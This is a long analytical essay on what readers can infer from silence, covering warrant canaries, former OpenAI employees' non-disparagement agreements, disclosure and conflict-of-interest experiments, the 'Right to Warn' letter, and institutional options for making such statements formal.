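In an invented example, 1,000 companies each publish a canary every six months. Orders reach 20 of them (2%), and 14 of those (70%) remove their canaries. Of the other 980 companies, 49 (5%) miss the deadline for innocent reasons. A reader sees 63 missing canaries, 14 of them caused by orders. A missing canary therefore raises the probability that a company has received an order from 2% to about 22%, but more than three in four missing canaries are still false alarms.

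If only 0.5% of the companies without an order missed the deadline, there would be about five false alarms beside the 14 true ones, and a missing canary would mean an order about 74% of the time. The change comes entirely from how reliably the companies without an order publish.

Dividing *r* by *f* gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the hidden event happened than if it did not. The ratio is 14 in the first case and 140 in the second. Readers who find odds easier can multiply them by this ratio. In the first case, odds of 1 to 49 become 14 to 49, which is again 22%.

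A canary that is still in place is also evidence. At the 5% lapse rate, 937 of the 1,000 canaries are still up, and six of them belong to companies with orders. The probability of an order falls from 2% to about 0.6%. More reliable publishers would barely lower it further, because 30% of the companies with orders left their canaries up. Their signers might not have known about the order, or their lawyers might have advised against removal.

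The base rate matters as much as the lapse rate. With *r* still at 70%, the results are:

| Chance of an order beforehand | Canary missing, 5% lapse rate | Canary missing, 0.5% lapse rate | Canary in place, 5% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 22% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 22% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 78% | 97% | 7% |

### Estimating the lapse rate

EFF saw many late and vanishing canaries but did not count them, so a reader has to estimate *f* from the publisher's own record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to that record, so even a perfect record leaves some chance of a lapse. After 20 editions on time, the estimated chance is one in 22, or about 5%. It takes almost 200 punctual editions to bring the estimate down to 0.5%.

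A weekly canary reaches 200 editions in about four years, but the chance of an order in any one week is also much smaller. If that chance is 2% over six months, it is less than 0.1% per week. Even if only 0.5% of editions are missed for other reasons, a single missed week indicates an order only about 10% of the time.

Waiting helps with both kinds of canary. Suppose that nine in ten careless publishers restore their canaries within a month, while companies with orders leave theirs down. The innocent lapse rate then falls from 5% for a canary that has just gone missing to 0.5% for one still missing a month later. In the example above, a reader who waits a month either learns that the alarm was false or raises the estimated probability of an order from 22% to 74%.

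### What is known about base rates

No one has measured how often secret orders reach companies that publish canaries. The nearest evidence comes from Bellon and colleagues, who collected transparency reports from 41 American companies that gave figures on national security letters. Thirteen companies said they had never received one, so at most 28 had. The true number could be lower, because most of those 28 reported the lowest official band, which includes zero.

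If all 28 received their first letter within ten years, and the chance of receiving one was the same every year, a rough upper estimate of that chance is about 11% a year, or a little under 6% in six months. That is probably too high for a typical canary publisher, because the sample included Amazon, Verizon and other very large companies. It could be too low for a small service popular with people the FBI investigates.

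Letters are also spread very unevenly across companies. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon reported the most, with up to 1,000–2,000 requests each in a year, and Apple and Google were the only others above the lowest band. The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Dividing that total by the number of American companies would give a base rate that is wrong for almost all of them.

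The totals are more useful for guessing which kind of order has arrived. Over the same period, ODNI counted between three and eight orders for business records a year under the part of the surveillance law that Section 215 had expanded. If a canary that covers both these orders and NSLs lapses today, an NSL is much more likely to be the cause. But a small number of orders can cover many targets. Under Section 702, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, there were no more than three orders in any of those years, and in 2025 they covered an estimated 349,823 targets.

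Even the official figures contain mistakes. Bellon and colleagues found that ODNI had overstated the number of requests in the 2021 letters by 23%. Nobody had publicly pointed out the error before the researchers told ODNI, which promised a correction.

### How long gags last

The length of gags matters because a company can still be under an old one when no new order has arrived. If 2% of companies receive an order every six months and each gag lasts five years, about 18% will be under a gag at any time. The starting estimate is therefore 2% for whether a company has received an order since its last canary, but 18% for whether a company with no canary is under a gag today.

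The five-year average is an assumption, because nobody outside the government knows how long gags usually last. Bellon and colleagues measured the time between the date on each published letter and its publication. Recent letters appeared to come out faster, at least partly because the study could include only those whose gags had already ended. A letter issued in 2022 with a four-year gag, for example, could not appear in a study finished in 2024. When the researchers simulated gags whose average length stayed at five years, the time to publication also appeared to decline.

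They then tried to correct for this. They assumed that gags were equally likely to end at any time up to some maximum, and that companies published a fixed share of the letters whose gags had ended. The maximum, N, is then:

N = (years since the letters were issued × letters issued × share that companies publish) / letters published so far

The formula gave no plausible answer, and its result depends heavily on what share of the letters they can publish companies actually do. Suppose, in round numbers, that the FBI issued 10,000 letters six years ago and companies have published 30. The formula then puts the longest gag at 2,000 years if companies publish every letter they can, but at ten years if they publish one in 200. Nobody knows the true share, and the researchers also suspected that gag lengths were not evenly spread to begin with.

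Companies published only 0.3% of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020, and Google accounted for 272 of the roughly 360 letters in the collection. So if a canary lapsed five years ago and no letter has appeared since, that is hardly any evidence of a false alarm. A company that cared enough to run a canary is more likely than a bank to publish its letter eventually, but it may still be waiting for permission.

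### A former employee who has not answered

A person on a list who has not said they are free of a non-disparagement agreement may still be under one. If people still under an agreement stay silent, then silence is evidence of an agreement only to the extent that people who are free would have said so.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an agreement binds a particular former employee. Out of 100 such people, 20 are bound and silent, and 80 are free to speak. If one in ten of the free people would speak up, the other 72 are silent too, and the chance that a silent person is bound is 20 in 92, or about 22%. If nine in ten would speak up, only eight free people are silent, and the chance rises to 20 in 28, or about 71%.

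The 2024 list of former OpenAI staff was close to the first case. About 12 of more than 500 people had said they were free. If 20% of the 500 were bound, about 3% of the free ones had spoken, so a missing name should have raised a reader's estimate that someone was bound only from 20% to about 20.5%. Asking people by name worked better. Four of the nine or so people asked this way replied. If half of all free people would reply when named, silence should raise the estimate from 20% to about 33%, which is enough to justify asking the person privately but hardly enough to justify an accusation.

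An explicit statement is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that a person has a 20% chance of being bound, that one free person in ten would say they are free, and that one bound person in a hundred would falsely say the same. When somebody states that they are free, the chance that they are bound falls to about 2%. If they say nothing, it rises only slightly, to about 22%.

### What six released employees can prove

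Piper's evidence included about six former employees, all of whom OpenAI had released. If OpenAI had left out 40% of its former staff, the chance that six people chosen at random would all have been released is 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 5%. If it had left out 10%, the chance is 53%. Her sample is therefore good evidence against a mostly fictitious release, but it is easily consistent with one that missed 50 people.

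This calculation assumes a random sample, but hers was made up of former employees who were willing to talk to a journalist about OpenAI. If OpenAI had wanted to keep its critics bound, it had reason not to release these people, so their release is more reassuring than the calculation suggests. But the sample is not evidence about people with mutual agreements, whom OpenAI did not release.

Piper had also heard from nobody who had been unexpectedly left out. That silence is stronger evidence that OpenAI hadn't left out many people than that it hadn't left out a few. If it had left out 50 people, and each had a 5% chance of contacting her, the chance of hearing from none of them would be about 8%. If it had left out five, the chance would be 77%. The main concern behind the list was a few people in important jobs, and her evidence was weakest for a group that small.

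### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller's silence might fully reveal the quality of their goods. In a simple example, quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and every seller knows the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, a 3, sellers of 4s and 5s will prove their quality. Buyers then realise that unlabelled products average only 2, so sellers of 3s prove theirs too. Sellers of 2s then do the same to distinguish their goods from the 1s. Only sellers of 1s stay silent, so buyers know that an unlabelled product is a 1. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

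The argument predicts that everyone on a list of former employees who is not bound will say so, and that readers can treat the rest as bound. This prediction failed badly in 2024, and later economic work helps explain why.

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure: the audience must know that the speaker has information, and disclosure must cost nothing. In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the first condition. In his model, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the speaker may have no evidence and cannot prove that she has none, so speakers with bad news can hide among those with nothing to report. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea for company managers, whose investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or bad news.

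*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states the general result that the more likely a speaker is to have information, the more reason there is to read silence as concealment. In the sellers example, suppose only half of the sellers know the quality of their goods, and the rest sell goods of average quality. Sellers who know they have a 1 or a 2 now keep quiet. Buyers should expect an unlabelled product to be worth about 2.6, so a seller with a 2 gains by hiding its quality and a seller with a 3 does not. If nine in ten sellers know their quality, only those with 1s hide it, and an unlabelled product is worth about 1.7 on average. If all of them know, an unlabelled product is worth 1.

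Former employees usually know whether they signed something, so they are not ignorant in Dye's sense. But some may not have seen the list, understood their release or had time to reply, and a reader cannot tell who they are. These people are like Dye's ignorant sellers, because their silence is innocent and makes everyone else's less suspicious. A company that has received no order is closer to Dye's original case, because it can say so but cannot prove it.

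Drawbacks to speaking have a similar effect, and Hilton gave several of them, such as the fear of retaliation, as reasons for former employees' silence. The speaker may also be unsure what the audience wants to hear, a problem discussed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. For example, "I am free to criticise OpenAI" might please a non-profit that evaluates AI models but worry a company thinking of hiring the speaker.

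Speakers can also disclose selectively. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a hedge fund that leaves poor early returns out of its record. This works because investors do not know when the fund began trading. A canary limited to a recent period can similarly leave out an earlier order, so a reader should check whether an older edition covered more.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

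*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory under conditions that should have favoured it. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Everyone knew the sender had seen the number, and reporting it was free, so in theory a blank report should have made receivers guess 1.

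Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones, which suggests that they did not expect receivers to assume that a blank report hid the lowest number. Their predictions of what receivers would do were accurate on average, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank report. For example, if senders withhold 1s and 2s equally often, the number behind a blank report averages 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 is guessing too high, which benefits the sender.

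Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when players did not get repeated feedback. Readers of canaries are in the same position or a worse one, because they usually never learn whether an alarm was true, and when they do, it may take years.

Other experiments found more suspicion of silence. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, some participants chose whether to be generous or mean in sharing money. They could then disclose that choice or keep quiet before other participants decided whether to trust them with more. The silent ones were trusted about as little as those who admitted having been mean, which is roughly what the unravelling argument predicts.

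John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found that people reacted to non-disclosure more strongly than the theory can justify. In one test, participants playing employers chose between a candidate who admitted to having received an F and one who declined to answer. There is no grade below F, so the second candidate could not have done worse. Yet 89% chose the one who admitted it, as PBS reported. They thought both had probably received an F, but that the one who refused to answer was less trustworthy. Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that people making a similar choice about whom to date also kept preferring the person who revealed the unsavoury facts. She warned against concluding that everyone should reveal their darkest secrets.

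These results can be reconciled because receivers in the number game had to work out what a blank report implied, while the employers saw the refusal directly. Many receivers inferred too little, and the employers judged the candidate's character by the refusal. Readers of company statements have made both mistakes. They overlooked the disappearance of Silent Circle's page, but read too much into Google's refusal to answer Wyden in 2025.

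Judging someone's character by their silence is particularly unfair when they are under a gag or a secrecy clause. John and colleagues found that people judged others harshly for choosing to hide information. A former employee who cannot legally answer has not made that choice, at least not when asked. Readers who cannot tell whether a silent person is legally bound or just busy have no good reason to think less of that person, but they can still trust the person's published opinions of the company a little less.

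### A procedure for readers

1. Write down the hidden event and the period. "Apple received an NSL between January and June" has a different base rate from "Apple is under some gag order".
2. Choose a low and a high base rate from similar companies or people, before considering the signal. If the only available figure comes from large companies, widen the range for a small one.
3. Estimate how often the same signal would appear innocently. For a canary, use the publisher's record of late editions. For a person, ask how many people in the same position who are known to be free have said so.
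4. Work through the formula, or count cases out of 1,000, at both ends of the range. If both answers would lead to the same decision, stop there.
5. If they would not, try to reduce the innocent explanations first, by waiting for another edition or asking the person privately. This usually changes the answer more than a better base rate would.
6. Count each piece of evidence once. A missing canary and a "no comment" may both come from the same cautious lawyer, and ten articles about one missing canary are still about one missing canary.

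## Whether institutions should make such statements formal

Readers can infer little from a former employee's silence, because most people who are free to speak never say that they are. An institution can make silence more informative by requiring an answer. If an AI safety institute asks every recruit whether any agreement limits what they may say about an AI company, a refusal to answer is much stronger evidence of a restriction than a name missing from a volunteer's spreadsheet.

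Institutions have five main options, which they can combine:

| Option | Who acts | What readers learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on taking a post in AI policy or evaluation | The recruit, at the new employer's request | Whether an agreement restricts this person | A secret contract may forbid an honest answer |
| Standing company-wide waiver | The company | That former staff are free to speak | Exceptions, or a promise only not to enforce |
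| Public register with a monitor | People or organisations renew entries, and the monitor checks them | Who has answered, and what has changed | Missed renewals, false alarms, lack of money |
| Legal ban on secret non-disparagement terms | Legislators | Nothing directly, but anyone under such a term may say so | Contracts under foreign law, informal pressure |
| Anonymous staff caveats | The company marks a statement, and staff annotate it | Whether insiders dispute a particular claim | Fear of exposure, or a company that marks only safe statements |

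Paul Christiano proposed staff caveats in a 2018 blog post, *Honest organizations*. For example, if a company promised to halt development until it had a certain safeguard, an employee who knew the safeguard had failed its tests could say so next to the promise.

### The dispute over officials and evaluators

The 2024 list of former OpenAI staff included at least 12 people working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations. Commenters disagreed about whether any of them who signed the exit agreement and kept quiet about it had done something wrong.

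One critic argued that OpenAI's releases did not settle the matter, because people had already taken positions of trust without disclosing their contracts. Another commenter asked readers to imagine an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares and, to keep them, has promised not to criticise the company. Anyone relying on her work would want to know about both the shares and the promise, but she has agreed to hide the promise. The commenter wrote that outsiders would be unwise to believe her even if she could truthfully swear that the promise had never influenced her.

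Jacob Hilton and others defended the signatories. Hilton mainly argued that officials and evaluators already had good reasons to stay neutral about individual companies. Another defender guessed that many signatories had forgotten the clause or were prepared to ignore it, and that a court would be less likely to enforce it against someone whose new job required criticism. People who had sold their shares also had less to fear from OpenAI. The same defender thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a serious breach of trust without clear evidence that the agreement had affected their decisions.

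The critics replied that a private intention to ignore a contract does not reassure the public, who cannot know about it. A lawsuit is also expensive and frightening, even for someone who would probably win. The critics thought outsiders could rarely obtain evidence of influence.

The critics were right about what the rule should be, because ordinary conflict-of-interest rules apply without proof of bias. A judge who owns shares in a company is expected to step aside from its case whether or not the shares would have swayed her. But the defenders were right about blame, since nobody had asked these people for a declaration and some may not have noticed the clause when they signed. Those who had noticed it could turn down the job, break the contract, ask OpenAI for permission to disclose it, or stay silent. OpenAI's agreement allowed signers to give information to government agencies, so a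 recruit might have been able to tell the US AI Safety Institute in private. That exception would not have helped someone joining a non-profit evaluator.

The two sides disagreed less about what to do next. The defender who objected to blaming individuals also suggested that people entering independent leadership positions should make a clear statement about conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. The same commenter wanted a consistent policy on selling shares, but warned that this could create odd incentives.

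### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

The 13 current and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 wanted to remove restrictions rather than have people declare them. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It asked companies to commit to four principles:

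1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with equity or other benefits that a person has already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
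4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore reduce the risk of leaks by building a process that its employees trusted.

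All four principles cover only concerns about risk. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, illustrated the limits with invented cases, including two he marks as bad examples. In one, a company invites staff to post frankly about their safety work, and an employee called Eve instead attacks her manager over something unrelated. In the other, the company is at fault for firing someone over a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. The restriction to risk makes the principles easier for a company to accept, but someone must still decide which complaints count. A former employee who thought the chief executive dishonest might not know whether the first principle protected her.

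OpenAI did not adopt the principles in its reply. According to AIWI, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Held also pointed to OpenAI's anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* noted that the committee included many of the company's own board members. Google did not respond to journalists, although one signatory still worked at Google DeepMind and another used to work there.

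OpenAI's releases in May had already partly met the first principle. The hotline partly met the second, but the signatories had asked for anonymity that staff could verify, and for a route to regulators and outside experts as well as to the company. Held's statement contained no promise on the fourth principle. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, told CNN that it was very hard for outsiders to tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

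The list of signatures supports the demand for anonymity. Five of the 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and all of them except Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind withheld their names.

### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Declaring a conflict of interest is supposed to help readers allow for it, and may also make the person declaring it behave better because others are watching. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported an experiment in which neither benefit appeared.

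They recruited 147 students to guess the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Half the students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion explained how the adviser was paid. Cain gives the results in his dissertation:

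| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between advisers' suggestions and estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and that they may also feel morally permitted to mislead someone who has been warned.

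Cain acknowledged a flaw in the design. People tended to underestimate the jars' contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The disclosed group's average guess was almost exactly right, and its errors were larger mainly because its guesses were more scattered. The fall in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

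*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second study that addressed most of this. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had photographs and detailed information, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds, which gave advisers a reputation to protect. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, while those paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

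Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe experiments in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers stood to gain if the person they advised chose the worse draw. When these advisers recommended the worse draw without revealing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice. When they disclosed their interest, 81% of people followed it, despite reporting less trust in the advice. Many felt that refusing would look like accusing the adviser of corruption or being unwilling to help the adviser.

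The pressure to follow an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest was weaker when people could decide in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict secretly from a third party. Most readers of a published AI evaluation are in a similar position, since they read it alone and have no relationship with its author. A minister meeting an adviser who has just declared a past agreement with OpenAI is much more exposed to this pressure. A civil servant could give the minister the declaration the day before, to allow time to think.

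### When people can avoid the conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) provides the most useful evidence for anyone designing a declaration. Advisers in its experiments knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only nine of the dots. In the first experiment, advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, and disclosure backfired as before. Advisers overstated the number by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose the conflict, and by 29 when they did not.

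In the second experiment, advisers could choose whether to accept the conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it, but only 33% did so when they knew they would have to disclose it. As a result, 35% of the people they advised came within ten dots of the right answer when advisers had to disclose, compared with 14% without disclosure. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

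A third experiment, with 248 advisers, added a voluntary system:

| Rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Advisees within ten dots |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 39% | 30% |
| Mandatory disclosure | 16% | 51% |
| Voluntary disclosure | 24% | 52% |

The difference between the mandatory and voluntary systems was too small to be statistically reliable. All 65 advisers in the voluntary group who had rejected the conflict chose to say so. Very few of the former OpenAI staff on the 2024 list did the same. But the researchers asked every adviser directly and warned them that the other person would know if they declined to answer. The advisers also had no former employers who might punish them. An institution that wants the same result should ask each person individually and make it public when someone does not answer.

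For AI researchers, the timing of the question matters as much as its wording. A researcher negotiating an exit agreement can still refuse to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. If evaluation organisations announce that they will ask about such agreements, she has another reason to refuse and a practical argument to use with the company. A researcher who signed five years ago is in a position more like that of the advisers who could not avoid the conflict. She might still be able to ask for a release, so an employer should ask about the agreement before appointing her and leave her time to get one.

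None of these experiments tested non-disparagement agreements. Their advisers stood to gain a few dollars by pushing a number up, while a former employee with such an agreement mainly has reason to leave things out. An evaluator who has declared an agreement might plausibly feel freer to go easy on the company, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite two studies by other researchers with more encouraging results. One suggests that disclosure works better when people can punish advisers for biased advice. In the other, people learned how to respond to disclosure through many rounds of feedback. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that either remedy is practical, because bias is usually hard to detect. Evaluators of AI models publish repeatedly under their own names, so a reputation for leniency could hurt them, but readers rarely find out what an evaluator left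 out.

### The costs of a formal rule

A requirement to declare puts pressure on people who have no public role. The 2024 list led some people who had never signed anything to explain themselves in public. An engineer who left OpenAI to work at a bank has no duty to tell anyone about her contracts. A rule should cover only people whose published work or official decisions affect AI companies, and it should cover all of them so that nobody is singled out as a suspect.

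Routine declarations may also have no effect on readers. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, and showed them suggested answers that were either 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a vague warning, modelled on financial small print, that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. Others were told exactly which way the source was trying to push them. Neither warning made a significant difference, and the students' answers still leaned towards the suggestions.

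If even a specific warning has little effect, a standard paragraph at the end of a 100-page evaluation will have less. Institutions should publish a declaration near the evaluator's conclusions only when it discloses something, and keep the others in a searchable list. They should expect the main benefit to come from researchers and companies avoiding restrictive agreements.

Companies may change their contracts so that the form's questions don't cover them. If the form covers only "non-disparagement agreements", a company could instead use a very broad confidentiality clause, or a consulting fee that stops when the former employee criticises the company. A better question would be whether any agreement, payment or asset depends on what the person says about an AI company. This would also cover someone whose former employer controls when she can sell her shares. It would not cover a secrecy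 agreement with a government, which needs a separate question.

Severe penalties could make declarations less informative. Someone who overlooked the clause in her exit papers could declare in good faith that she had no such agreement. If an institution dismissed people for every false answer, careful recruits would write "not to my knowledge" and good candidates might not apply. It would be fairer to penalise only people who knew their answer was false, and to give others a month to correct theirs. A late renewal should appear in a register as "no current statement", without any suggestion of wrongdoing.

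### Choosing an option for each purpose

A company-wide waiver is the best way to deal with agreements people have already signed, because only the company knows everyone it has bound and people can benefit without identifying themselves. Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's emails in 2024 reached most former staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic both left exceptions. A good waiver would be a signed, irrevocable document that also ended the duty of secrecy. If the company kept its mutual agreements, it could publish how many there were without naming anyone.

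Waivers do not stop a company from writing new secret contracts, and a new company may never have made such a promise. AIWI quotes a Lawfare comment that OpenAI's promises "did not change the underlying legal reality" that had allowed it to propose the agreements. For future contracts, legislators should make it unlawful to offer or enforce any term that stops people from revealing that they have promised not to criticise someone. Existing statutes protect some disclosures but do not go this far.

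Such a ban would remove the need for personal canaries about non-disparagement, since anyone under an agreement could say so. Disclosure would be optional, so a former employee who had settled a harassment claim and wanted privacy could still keep it. The promise not to criticise would remain in force, so readers would know that someone might be withholding criticism but not what it was. Legislators could ban the promise too, although this would be harder to justify where both sides had freely agreed to it.

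Employers should require a declaration for senior posts in AI policy and evaluation, and they need not wait for legislation. This option has the best experimental support, if people know about the requirement before they sign anything. Until a ban exists, the form needs a third answer besides "yes" and "no", such as "I cannot answer this question fully". An employer can ask a candidate who chooses that answer to seek a release.

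A public register suits evaluation organisations better than individuals. There are far fewer such organisations, their staff can renew an entry as part of their job, and their funding and rights to publish change often enough to be worth tracking. A register would need common wording and dates from the start to avoid the monitoring trouble that Canary Watch had.

Public grading may also help. Sah and Loewenstein report that when an American medical students' association began grading hospitals' conflict-of-interest policies, many hospitals strengthened them. The AI Safety Index already grades AI companies in a similar way and could add a grade for secret contract terms.

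Of the five options, only Christiano's caveats could show readers whether a company's claims are true. They would work best for claims that many employees can check. Suppose a claim is false and each employee who knows this has a 10% chance of adding a caveat. The chance that nobody adds one is 35% if ten people know and 4% if 30 do. A statement without caveats would therefore be fairly reassuring if it described a policy that the whole research staff uses, but not if it described a secret test known to five people.

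The company should not run the system itself, because it could delete caveats or try to trace who wrote them. An outside host could use a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves a message came from a member of a group without revealing which member. This would not protect someone whose caveat contained something only two people knew. The host would also need to reject caveats like Eve's complaint about her manager, and the company would have to waive its confidentiality rules for the caveats the host accepts. The idea appears to be untested, so a company could start with a single promise about when it would pause development and see whether its staff will comment on it.
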